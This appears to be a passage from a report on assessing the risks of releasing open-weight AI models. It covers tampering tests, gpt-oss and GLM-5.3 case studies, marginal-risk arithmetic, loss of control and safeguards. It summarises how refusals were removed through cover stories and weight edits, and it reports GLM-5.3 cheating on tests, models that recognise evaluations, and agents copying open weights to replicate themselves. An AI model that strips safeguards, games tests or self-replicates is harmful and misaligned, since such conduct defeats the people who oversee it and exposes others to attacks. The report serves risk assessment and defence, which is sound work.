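| Ordinary user | Runs models with existing software and published jailbreaks, without changing the weights | M, its popular quantized copies and the uncensored variants already online |
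| Skilled developer | Uses one machine and public tools for adapters and model editing | Variants that one person could make in a few days |
| Professional team | Can do full fine-tuning and build agents around the model | A variant trained for one kind of harm, with suitable tools |
| Well-resourced actor | Has expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's | A variant that has had long further training on specialist data |

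One capable actor can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users then only have to download it. An assessor who concentrates on ordinary users because there are so many of them could overlook this.

The chance that somebody does this rises quickly with the number of people who could. If N teams are able to make a dangerous variant and each has an independent chance p of publishing one this year, the chance of at least one publication is

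1 − (1 − p)^N

If 200 teams each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. Many teams try to remove refusals, judging by how many people already publish uncensored models. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, according to Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026).

Some capable actors would keep their variants private. For example, an intelligence agency that trained M to attack power stations would have little reason to publish its variant. The assessor therefore needs separate estimates for the worst variant that someone would plausibly publish and the worst that a rich organisation could make for its own use.

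### A procedure, applied to Model M

A tampering test has six steps:

1. **Choose the harms.** The assessor picks hacking, because M is good at programming.
2. **Choose the actor.** A professional team is a sensible choice, since it could publish a variant for everyone else.
3. **Set the budget.** The testers get four engineers, a server with eight data-centre processors, two weeks and a fixed sum to spend on data.
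4. **Modify the model.** They try several approaches within the budget, in a secure environment, and keep the most dangerous result.
5. **Measure it.** They use tasks that were not in the training data and give the model the tools a real attacker would have.
6. **Compare it.** They run the same tasks on the untampered M, on other open-weight models and on closed models.

Suppose the test produces these invented results.

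| System | Hacking tasks completed |
|---|---|
| M as published | 3% |
| M without refusals | 12% |
| M without refusals and with training in hacking | 17% |
| The same variant with an attacker's tools | 26% |
| Best existing open-weight model, modified and equipped the same way | 24% |
| Best closed model, with its safeguards | 2% |
| Best closed model, without its safeguards | 60% |

The worst variant completes almost nine times as many tasks as the published M. Of the 23 extra points, removing refusals accounts for 9, training for 5 and tools for 9, so testers who removed only the refusals would have missed more than half of the increase.

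To measure marginal risk, testers have to modify the existing open-weight model as thoroughly as they modified M. If they had left it as published and it had scored 5%, M would have appeared to increase risk dramatically. Tse and colleagues note that most current evaluations don't make such systematic comparisons.

The closed model's 60% result shows how far M is behind the most capable systems, but its 2% result is closer to what an attacker can get from a closed model today.

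### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

The researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them with a web browser available. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. For hacking, they trained it as an agent on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the trained models with other open-weight models and with closed ones.

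In both fields, the trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model from April 2025. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level of ability at which its safety rules call for stronger safeguards. The trained gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing the weights.

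The test was unusually demanding, because OpenAI's own researchers know more about training gpt-oss than almost any attacker would. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

The comparison with other open-weight models is better evidence about added risk than the comparison with o3. The public could use o3 only through OpenAI's servers, with filters and monitoring, whereas anyone can run gpt-oss without them. A weaker model without safeguards may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses to help, so gpt-oss could add risk even if it is less capable than o3.

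OpenAI also tested its own model against its own threshold and then decided whether to release it, although outside experts reviewed the method. The study covered two kinds of harm and one main way of modifying a model. Casper and colleagues point out that research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning, although merging, quantization and edits to a model's internal workings can also make it less safe.

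The result is also dated. It shows what OpenAI could get out of gpt-oss with the training methods and tools of mid-2025, but people can keep modifying the same weights as methods and tools improve. Developers of the best new open-weight models can also no longer argue that their models don't exceed o3's capabilities.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. During that time it evaluated the model with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders five months earlier because of its hacking ability.

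Fasano and colleagues measured how often each model could build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Vonk gives the full figures.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Full control of programs from open-source projects, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

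The difference of six exploits in the browser test could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test, and Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, but GLM-5.3's four successes are weak evidence for that conclusion. A model with a true success rate of 2% would score zero on 100 single attempts about 13% of the time, so the improvement over GLM-5.2 may be smaller than it looks.

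The researchers also let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

#### Willingness after tampering

GLM-5.3 refuses if someone openly asks it to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tried three ways to get past this refusal in a simulated setting, with 50 trials each. The model complied in 64% of trials when they gave it a cover story and in 92% when they used a technique that Anthropic's servers don't allow for Claude. After they edited the refusals out of the weights, it complied every time.

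They report that these attacks didn't succeed against safeguarded Claude models. However, only the cover story allowed a direct comparison, because outsiders can't apply the other two methods to Claude. Blocking those methods is an advantage of keeping weights private, but it isn't evidence that Claude's training is more robust than GLM-5.3's.

Editing GLM-5.3's weights cost about $4,400 in computing time, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The edited model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, more than ten times as many as M, so the same work on M would probably be cheaper.

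The three methods made GLM-5.3 more likely to use the hacking ability it already had. None of them makes a model better at hacking, so a professional team might exceed the 12% success rate by training the model further or building better tools for it.

#### Other tests of the same model

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't publish its own weights, so independent results are important. According to Vonk, CAISI had said twelve days earlier that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, but put it about four months behind the best US models. That gap is at the short end of the range AISI found earlier in the year.

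In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, the source of Anthropic's browser test, while the best US model scored 100%. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model that was already ahead of GLM-5.2, had scored 32%. On ExploitGym, another set of hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best US model scored 44.4%.

CAISI's 61.1% is compatible with Anthropic's 12%. Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt, whereas CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds in 12% of them would succeed at least once in three tries nearly a third of the time. Partial credit could account for much of the remaining gap. An assessor should check how each group counted before comparing M's score with a published one.

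Both groups tested the US models without their safeguards. The comparison therefore shows how the models' abilities differ, but most attackers can use only one of them without safeguards.

The security company Irregular tested longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

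High test scores don't show how much harm has followed a model's release. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert sees this as a weakness in the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model, if any, an attacker used.

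### How tampering tests go wrong

Many tests use too small a budget. Developers often report that their safeguards meant to resist retraining can withstand thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that even the best of these safeguards have held for only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples can reverse attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. The number of steps is also a poor measure of effort, since several thousand may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The assessor should state the budget in money, time and skill.

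Variants trained with the same recipe can also differ in safety by chance, so testers who train only one may miss a less safe one. They should train several with each recipe and report the highest score as well as the average.

#### Missing tools

A model may lack knowledge that it can easily look up. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats because its developers had filtered its training data. It could still answer questions about these threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers. A test without documents or a web browser would have made the model look safer than it was.

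The software around the model also affects what it can do, as the gains from OpenClaw's skills showed. An assessor who tests M in a plain chat window could badly underestimate an agent built on it.

#### Better training methods later

GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a worst-case estimate can become outdated. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai states that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant or agent. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

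GLM-5.2's weights were public by June. Someone estimating its worst case then would have needed to foresee how much Z.ai would improve it by August. Most outsiders couldn't have matched that improvement, because Z.ai has ample resources, its own data and knowledge of the model. But a test that imitated only a skilled developer would have missed most of it, and methods that only a large company can use often become cheaper.

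Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again whenever the training data, training methods, tools or form of release change materially. For M, the assessor should also repeat the test when outsiders develop a much better training method or agent, even if M's developer has changed nothing. Each result should include the test's date and budget. A year later, "M's worst variant completes 26% of tasks" would mislead a reader who doesn't know that four engineers had two weeks.

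#### Models that recognise tests or cheat

Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Tse and colleagues. A model that behaves differently when tested could score too low on tests of dangerous ability or too high on tests of safety. Training it to succeed at the dangerous-ability tasks should make the low scores less likely, because the training rewards the model for using its abilities, but testers can't be sure that they have measured everything it can do.

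Cheating can inflate a model's scores. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 ignored instructions and cheated in Irregular's separate tests. Such a model may get credit for a skill it lacks, though its rule-breaking is itself worrying. Testers should read a sample of the records of the model's attempts, including the successful ones.

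#### Agents and groups of variants

Most tampering tests examine one modified model at a time. Palisade's experiments are an exception because they tested agents over a whole sequence of actions, in which open-weight models copied themselves between machines. A test of M should include agents that keep a memory, rewrite their templates and can start new copies, since a variant that looks harmless in conversation may behave differently over several days.

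Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risks out of their list of risks to identify. They argue that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these risks worse than offering a model through a provider does, and say they will add them if such evidence appears. But few tests look for it, so its absence is only weakly reassuring. A developer could follow their framework carefully and still learn little about how M's variants will affect one another once many people are choosing among them.

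An assessor could start with a small experiment in which twenty agents, based on different variants of M, collect debts from the same customers in a simulated town. After every round, the agents that recovered the most money would pass their templates to the others, with small changes. The assessor would record threats, false claims and messages per customer. To find out whether competition caused any increase, they would run a second town in which the templates to pass on were chosen at random.

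## Comparing the risk with centralised deployment

To judge whether publishing Model M was a mistake, an assessor has to compare what happens after publication with what would have happened otherwise. Even a thorough test of M's worst variant isn't enough, because some attackers could do the same damage with other tools, and others might have got M to help them even if it had stayed on its developer's servers.

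### What marginal risk measures

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, break an estimate of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible, into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
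4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (Kapoor et al., 2024) checks seven earlier studies of misuse against a six-step framework for assessing the risk that open models add, and finds six of the studies incomplete. Those six could still be right about the danger, but on their own they don't show that open-weight models increase it.

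Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two harms. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that automatically find security flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of a criminal succeeding this way with an open-weight model. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned image models had made these images much easier to produce than Photoshop had, and many of the models were small enough to run on a phone. An assessor therefore needs a separate estimate for each harm.

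Their conclusion about security flaws dates from February 2024 and needs redoing, now that GLM-5.3 has found unknown flaws in a popular browser.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, NTIA (2024), used the same idea in a report ordered by President Biden. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater than the risk from a similar model with closed weights.
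- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from lesser AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion weights.
- It comes from future releases and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

A dangerous model can have a marginal risk close to zero if an equally dangerous one is already public. NTIA warns that a low marginal risk doesn't make publishing the model wise.

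NTIA also recognises that most research covers models that are already out, so the evidence for restricting a model's weights might come only after their release. NTIA called measuring marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), and recommended monitoring open-weight models without mandating restrictions. Collecting evidence first is sensible when a decision is reversible, but a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights.

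Assessing marginal risk is still the standard approach. Tse and colleagues use it to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. They propose the most scrutiny for models that exceed the closed frontier, standard evaluations for models that match it, and lighter measures for models well below it. This scale could understate the danger of weaker models, since even a model well below the closed frontier may be the most useful one a criminal can get.

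### Counting the people a release adds

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack and that 250 of them already have the capability from other sources. If M's developer offers the model only through its own servers, ten more people gain the capability by getting past the safeguards, for a total of 260. If the developer publishes the weights, the total is 300.

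marginal risk of opening = 300 − 260 = 40 people

Compared with not releasing M at all, publication adds 50 people. Both figures are correct, so an assessor should always state the baseline.

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one, even though forty people in a thousand may seem acceptable for one release. The table shows what happens if developers release five models like M, each giving the capability to different people.

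| Releases so far | Capable people if all are closed | Capable people if all are open | Added by opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 300 | 40 |
| 2 | 270 | 350 | 80 |
| 3 | 280 | 400 | 120 |
| 4 | 290 | 450 | 160 |
| 5 | 300 | 500 | 200 |

Each developer can accurately report that opening its model gave the capability to only 40 more people, but together the releases raised the share of would-be attackers who have it from 30% to 50%. The total would be lower if the releases helped some of the same people, since a fifth model no better than the fourth would help few new ones. An assessor can detect the cumulative increase by comparing the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed earlier date, as well as with the risk just before that release.

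Developers sometimes argue that a rival would soon publish an equally capable model. If the rival would do so in three months, publishing M gives 40 people the capability three months early, which is a much smaller harm than giving it to them permanently. But the rival may be using the same argument to justify its own release. If both publish for that reason, the 40 people keep the capability, even though each developer regards its own contribution as temporary.

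#### Harm without misusers

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse. They set aside AI takeover scenarios and acknowledge that their method can't account for risks nobody has thought of. Their definition also leaves out a careless model variant that spreads among well-meaning businesses.

The assessor can make the same kind of comparison for that case by counting users instead of misusers. Suppose 10,000 businesses use variants of M, and 800 of them (8%) have a variant that lost its safeguards by accident. Without M, 7,000 of the businesses would have used another open-weight family with the same 8% rate, and 3,000 would have bought a closed service with its safeguards intact. There would then have been 560 unsafe deployments, so M adds 240. Attributing all 800 to M would overstate its effect, while counting only misuse would leave them all out.

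### Four dimensions and a lower threshold

In the framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, Tse and colleagues give more detail about where the risk comes from by estimating the likelihood and severity of harm along four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when M's weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and supervision | M can run in a hospital or in a private project that nobody supervises |
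| Threat source | Whoever or whatever could trigger harm, including attackers, human error and faults in the model | Every kind of attacker gets access at once, and later makers can introduce new faults |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | The relevant ability is what a well-resourced group could get out of M by modifying it |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders can adapt M to protect their own systems |

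The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it a society can absorb. A model could therefore be acceptable in a country with good defences but not in one without them. A developer can't publish weights only in well-defended countries, so the assessor should also consider the least prepared countries.

Better defences can offset some of the added risk. Suppose that defences stop 20% of capable attackers if M stays closed, which leaves 208 of the 260. If M's weights were public, defenders would have to stop about 31% of the 300 to leave 208. It is hard to say whether they could, because Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks.

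Tse and colleagues argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A provider's customer checks, filters and bans stop some attacks that a capable model would otherwise make possible, and an open-weight release loses that protection.

Suppose society will tolerate 5 successful attacks per 100 attempts. If the provider of a closed model blocks 80% of attempts, up to 25% of the remaining attempts can succeed, since 0.2 × 25% = 5%. An open-weight model has no such controls, so its limit is 5%. But if attackers get past the provider's controls half of the time, the closed model's limit falls to 10%. The case for a much lower limit for open-weight models therefore depends on how well providers' controls work. Tse and colleagues leave the size of the difference to a "holistic judgment".

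#### Three release zones

The thresholds place each model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the full weights with documentation, then watches for effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Restricts access or releases the model in stages |
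| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release |

Publishing weights makes the most difference in the yellow zone. A provider can often make a yellow-zone model tolerable with identity checks and filters, but these controls stop working once the weights are public. Only safety training still applies, and people can undo it cheaply. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to report wider uncertainty for open-weight models. For M, "between 10 and 90 more capable attackers" might reflect the uncertainty better than a single estimate of 40.

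If M is found after publication to belong in the red zone, its developer can no longer suspend the release. Hosting platforms, companies that use M and governments would have to respond instead.

### How the two regimes compare

The table compares centralised deployment with open-weight release on six points.

| | Centralised deployment | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The provider can look for misuse in its traffic; outsiders see only what it lets them see | Nobody can watch all the use, but anyone can examine the weights |
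| Correction | One change reaches every user | Each holder decides whether to install a correction |
| Reach | Customers the provider accepts | Anyone with suitable hardware, including people without a reliable internet connection |
| Accountability | One company clearly runs the model | Developers, modifiers, hosts and users share responsibility |
| Shared flaws | A fault can affect all customers at once | A fault in a base model can affect most of its variants |
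| Concentration of power | The provider decides what behaviour is acceptable | Many people can decide for themselves |

#### Correcting a faulty model

OpenAI's central control over GPT-4o allowed it to send users a faulty update that made the model flatter them, but also to restore the previous version. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI can't take back its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way.

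The difference is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a closed service has a million daily users, and the provider withdraws a faulty update after four days. That is 4 million user-days of exposure. Now suppose M's developer publishes an update with the same fault, and 50,000 of M's million users install it before a correction appears. If 40,000 of them take the correction after an average of 30 days and the other 10,000 keep the faulty version for a year, the exposure is

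40,000 × 30 + 10,000 × 365 = 4.85 million user-days

The totals are similar, although the closed update affected everyone briefly and the open one affected a few people for much longer. Open-weight users had some protection because most of them hadn't updated.

They don't have that protection if the fault was in the original release. If all one million users of M have the fault and the same proportions take the correction, exposure rises to 97 million user-days, about 24 times that of the closed service. Centralised deployment therefore has its clearest advantage when a serious fault goes unnoticed until after the first release.

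#### When central controls fail

Providers can't use these controls on problems they fail to notice. A request to find flaws in a program may come from a criminal or from the program's maintainer, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably tell the difference. In GPT-4o's case, outside evaluators identified the problem.

The safeguards on closed models also fail when attackers target them. Developers have made their models more resistant to jailbreaks, but Bengio and colleagues report that attackers "still succeed at a high rate". Customers can weaken a closed model's refusals through the provider's fine-tuning service, as early experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. Attackers can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

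A developer could also lose control of a closed model if someone stole its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Stolen weights could be more dangerous than published ones, because they would probably come from a more capable model and defenders might not know they had been stolen.

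The closed baseline should include the risk of theft. Suppose there is a 10% chance that thieves take M's weights and post them online, with the same effect as an open release. The expected number of capable attackers under centralised deployment is then 0.9 × 260 + 0.1 × 300 = 264, so opening M adds 36 attackers instead of the 40 it would add if theft were impossible.

#### Responsibility and private power

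People harmed by a closed model know which company ran it. An open-weight model may pass through many developers in several countries, and Casper and colleagues point out that any of them could introduce harmful behaviour. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this by treating someone who modifies a model as its "provider" if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This could cover a team that gave a model dangerous new skills, but probably not any of ten fine-tuners who each weakened its refusals a little.

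A company can be easy to identify without being answerable to the public. Kapoor and colleagues object that developers of closed models decide alone what the models may say and do, even though people increasingly rely on these models for information and communication. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-4o although some users had formed attachments to it. A provider could also change how its model discusses an election without telling users, who would have no earlier version to go back to.

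Publishing weights spreads this power less widely than it may seem. Kapoor and colleagues expect more competition among companies that build on the models, but little change in the highly concentrated markets for computing and specialised hardware. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would give the main chipmaker control of the main platform for hosting open-weight models.

#### Whether variety protects against shared flaws

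Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open-weight models reduce the danger of everyone depending on the same system. They compare that danger to Meltdown and Spectre, hardware flaws that exposed huge numbers of computers because their processors had similar designs. People customise open-weight models in different ways, so the resulting models may not all fail together.

Tse and colleagues worry about the reverse, that flaws in a few base models will spread to many applications. Both can be right, because they describe different faults. Fine-tuning can make M's 400 variants differ in tone, language and skills, which protects against a fault in any one of those customisations. If the fault is in M itself, the variants offer hardly more protection than one closed model, and their owners have no central source of repairs. A town can reduce the risk of simultaneous failures by using models from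 several unrelated families, open or closed.

### What openness is worth

Comparing only the risks would nearly always favour keeping weights private. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks or account for the downsides of withholding it.

Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement without limiting it to such models. This matters because their framework is meant for frontier models, which may well be dangerous.

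NTIA applies the same test to benefits as to risks, so a benefit that closed models provide equally well doesn't count. A law firm that could have fine-tuned M through the developer's servers therefore gains little from having the weights, while a hospital that can't send records to another company gains much more.

| Benefit | What an assessor can measure | What is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
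| Outside scrutiny | Flaws that outsiders report, and the time until someone fixes them | Flaws the developer would have found anyway |
| Research | Studies that need access to the weights, and successful replications | The value of what researchers learn |
| Defence | Security flaws that defenders find and repair with open-weight models | Attacks that never happen as a result |
| Diffusion of power | Developers' market shares, prices and the languages models support | Whether people have more say over the AI they use |

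Research provides some of the clearest examples. Researchers can need access to a model's internals and a version that stays available, and some projects also need a model without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. But for some questions, such as how a bias in the training data affects a model, researchers need the data as well as the weights.

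Benefits to cyber defence are harder to attribute to openness. Organisations can run an open-weight model inside their own networks, respond faster to attacks and depend less on a few providers. However, defenders can also use closed models. For example, Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting a software flaw in 2025. To show that open weights add a benefit, an assessor would need cases in which defenders couldn't have used a closed model or would have acted too late with one.

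The economic benefits are also uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, so they turned to related fields. Open science contributes €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy by one estimate, and open-source software contributes about 2.2% of national GDP in the long run by another. These figures make a large benefit from open-weight models plausible but don't measure it, because software that anyone can inspect and rebuild differs from a model released without its data or training code.

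Diffusion of power is the hardest of the four to measure, and download figures don't capture its value. It may be the most important for some countries, because a government that can run its own model doesn't lose the service when a foreign company or government cuts off access.

### The dispute over loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their framework's list of risks because of a lack of evidence that open release makes it worse. But the red lines they take from an earlier framework include loss of control. A developer who followed their advice would suspend the release of a model that crossed that red line, but wouldn't have to study whether open release itself makes loss of control more likely.

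Müller and colleagues believe it does. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that the conditions for AI to go feral "are not hypothetical in decentralized settings".

#### What each group counts as evidence

Tse and colleagues are waiting for evidence of a difference between open-weight release and centralised deployment. Nobody can compare actual cases because, as far as anyone knows, loss of control in the strict sense hasn't happened under either. Experiments could compare the risks, but few researchers have tried to run them.

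To show how such a process could work, Müller and colleagues cite simulated worlds in which parasites evolved and experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. In their reply to Boudry, they also cite the agreement between their own "intuition" and that of Hendrycks, although the reply's title calls the threat "too grave to be left to intuition". They compare the situation to the time before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to people and stricter rules could have reduced the danger. Such comparisons show that a disaster is possible, but not how likely it is or how much open weights add to the chance.

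The lack of evidence that Tse and colleagues point to is informative only if people have looked hard enough. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that open release does or doesn't make loss of control more likely. If it does, suppose that existing research had a 20% chance of showing it. After finding nothing, the assessor's probability that open release makes matters worse is

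(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

The probability has barely moved from 50%. If the research had been thorough enough to have a 90% chance of finding the effect, the same failure to find it would lower the probability to about 9%.

In Palisade's replication tests, which provide evidence about one part of the process, closed models that couldn't reach their own weights copied Qwen's instead. Open weights therefore remove one obstacle to self-replication, since an agent doesn't have to steal the weights. They also make recovery harder, because nobody can withdraw every copy.

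However, the most capable models are closed, so the first system able to escape its developer's control might be one whose weights were never released. Open weights also let outside researchers study how models deceive or resist correction, which could help prevent loss of control in both open and closed models. The overall effect is uncertain, but there is now too much evidence for a developer to ignore the question.

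#### Who should have to prove what

NTIA's recommendation in effect put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Özcan and colleagues put it on developers, arguing that they should release a model openly only with credible evidence that the risks can be managed. Müller and colleagues go furthest, calling for decisions to be based on the worst outcome that experts consider possible and for AI reproduction to be kept under complete central control.

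Their argument leaves out how much a restriction would help. Withholding a model is worthwhile if

Δp × L > B

where Δp is the amount by which withholding it lowers the chance of disaster, L is the loss from the disaster, and B is the benefit that people give up. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, withholding M makes sense when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in 10,000. The disaster could be quite likely and Δp still tiny, because similar weights are already public. If L is the collapse of society, almost any Δp seems large enough, but the same reasoning would also count against centralised deployment of the most capable models. And a few companies with complete control over AI reproduction would have exactly the private power that worries Kapoor and colleagues.

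Irreversibility is a better reason to put some of the burden of proof on developers. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public, so waiting keeps both options available. Waiting is most valuable when a model would go well beyond what is already public, so the developer of such a model should have to provide evidence before releasing it. When a model adds almost nothing to what people can already download, the burden should be on those who want to restrict it.

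The evidence also has to be something a developer can realistically produce. A developer can test whether modified versions of M copy themselves, obtain computing power or resist shutdown more successfully than modified versions of the best existing open-weight model, though nobody can prove that no descendant of M will ever escape human control. Rana and Singh ask for a similar "reproducible framework" for deciding when a system needs stricter control.

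M's worst variant was only slightly better at hacking than the best existing open-weight model, but that isn't enough to determine M's effect on loss of control. If nobody has made the same comparison for self-replication and resistance to shutdown, the assessor should record that effect as unknown.

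## Tracking variants and limiting harm

Nobody can recall Model M, but its developer still decides what goes into the next model, and many other people can influence which variants of M spread. The developer's measures are the hardest to undo, because they take effect before anyone else has a copy.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. If the model never learned how to make a biological weapon, removing its refusals wouldn't help anyone make one. Only the base model's developer can do this filtering, and mistakes are expensive because they may come to light only at the end of a long training run.

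O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Deep Ignorance*. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier decided which of them to remove. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text, then tried to teach them the missing material, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, while safeguards added after training withstood several hundred steps at best. Filtering did not worsen the models' performance on unrelated tasks. It took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but Casper and colleagues point out that it also removed many harmless documents.

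Filtering harmful knowledge out of an open-weight model's training data would keep all of its variants from inheriting that knowledge. A variant's maker could still add it from another source, for example by distilling an unfiltered model.

A user can also supply the information later, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they gave a filtered model a textbook, and a variant of M with a web browser could look it up. Human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model that knows nothing about a subject might still search poorly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

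Filtering works better against some dangers than others. Removing a whole field of science seems to work, but filtering hasn't produced lasting changes in simple tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking is especially hard for M to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering also wouldn't stop the invoice agent from threatening people, because it needs no dangerous knowledge to do so.

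### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers use tamper-resistant training to try to build safeguards that survive later changes to the weights. One approach simulates an attacker during training and adjusts the model until the attack works less well. Another, called unlearning, uses training to try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model.

Unlearning has had poor results so far. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. More durable safeguards usually reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. A newer idea is to confine certain abilities to separate modules during training and leave those modules out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

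Fine-tuning is so cheap that even a large improvement in safeguards might do little to stop a determined attacker. A safeguard that withstood ten times as much fine-tuning might raise the attacker's cost from tens of dollars to hundreds.

The case for tamper resistance is stronger when refusals are lost by accident than when someone is attacking the model. In the earlier example, making accidental losses five times rarer lowered the eventual share of copies without refusals from 53.5% to about 11%. A method that achieved this would protect much of M's family, even if any competent attacker could defeat it. Developers would need to test for this separately by fine-tuning the model on ordinary data. The result with ten unrelated examples suggests that some current methods would fail such a test.

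Developers of open-weight models report using few methods to track variants or limit harm. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. The developers of six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace models derived from theirs. Some developers may have used these methods without saying so.

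### Staged release and GLM-5.3

A developer can give a few people access to a model before releasing it to everyone. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. It planned to spend the two weeks before the weights came out testing and strengthening the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the most sensitive features.

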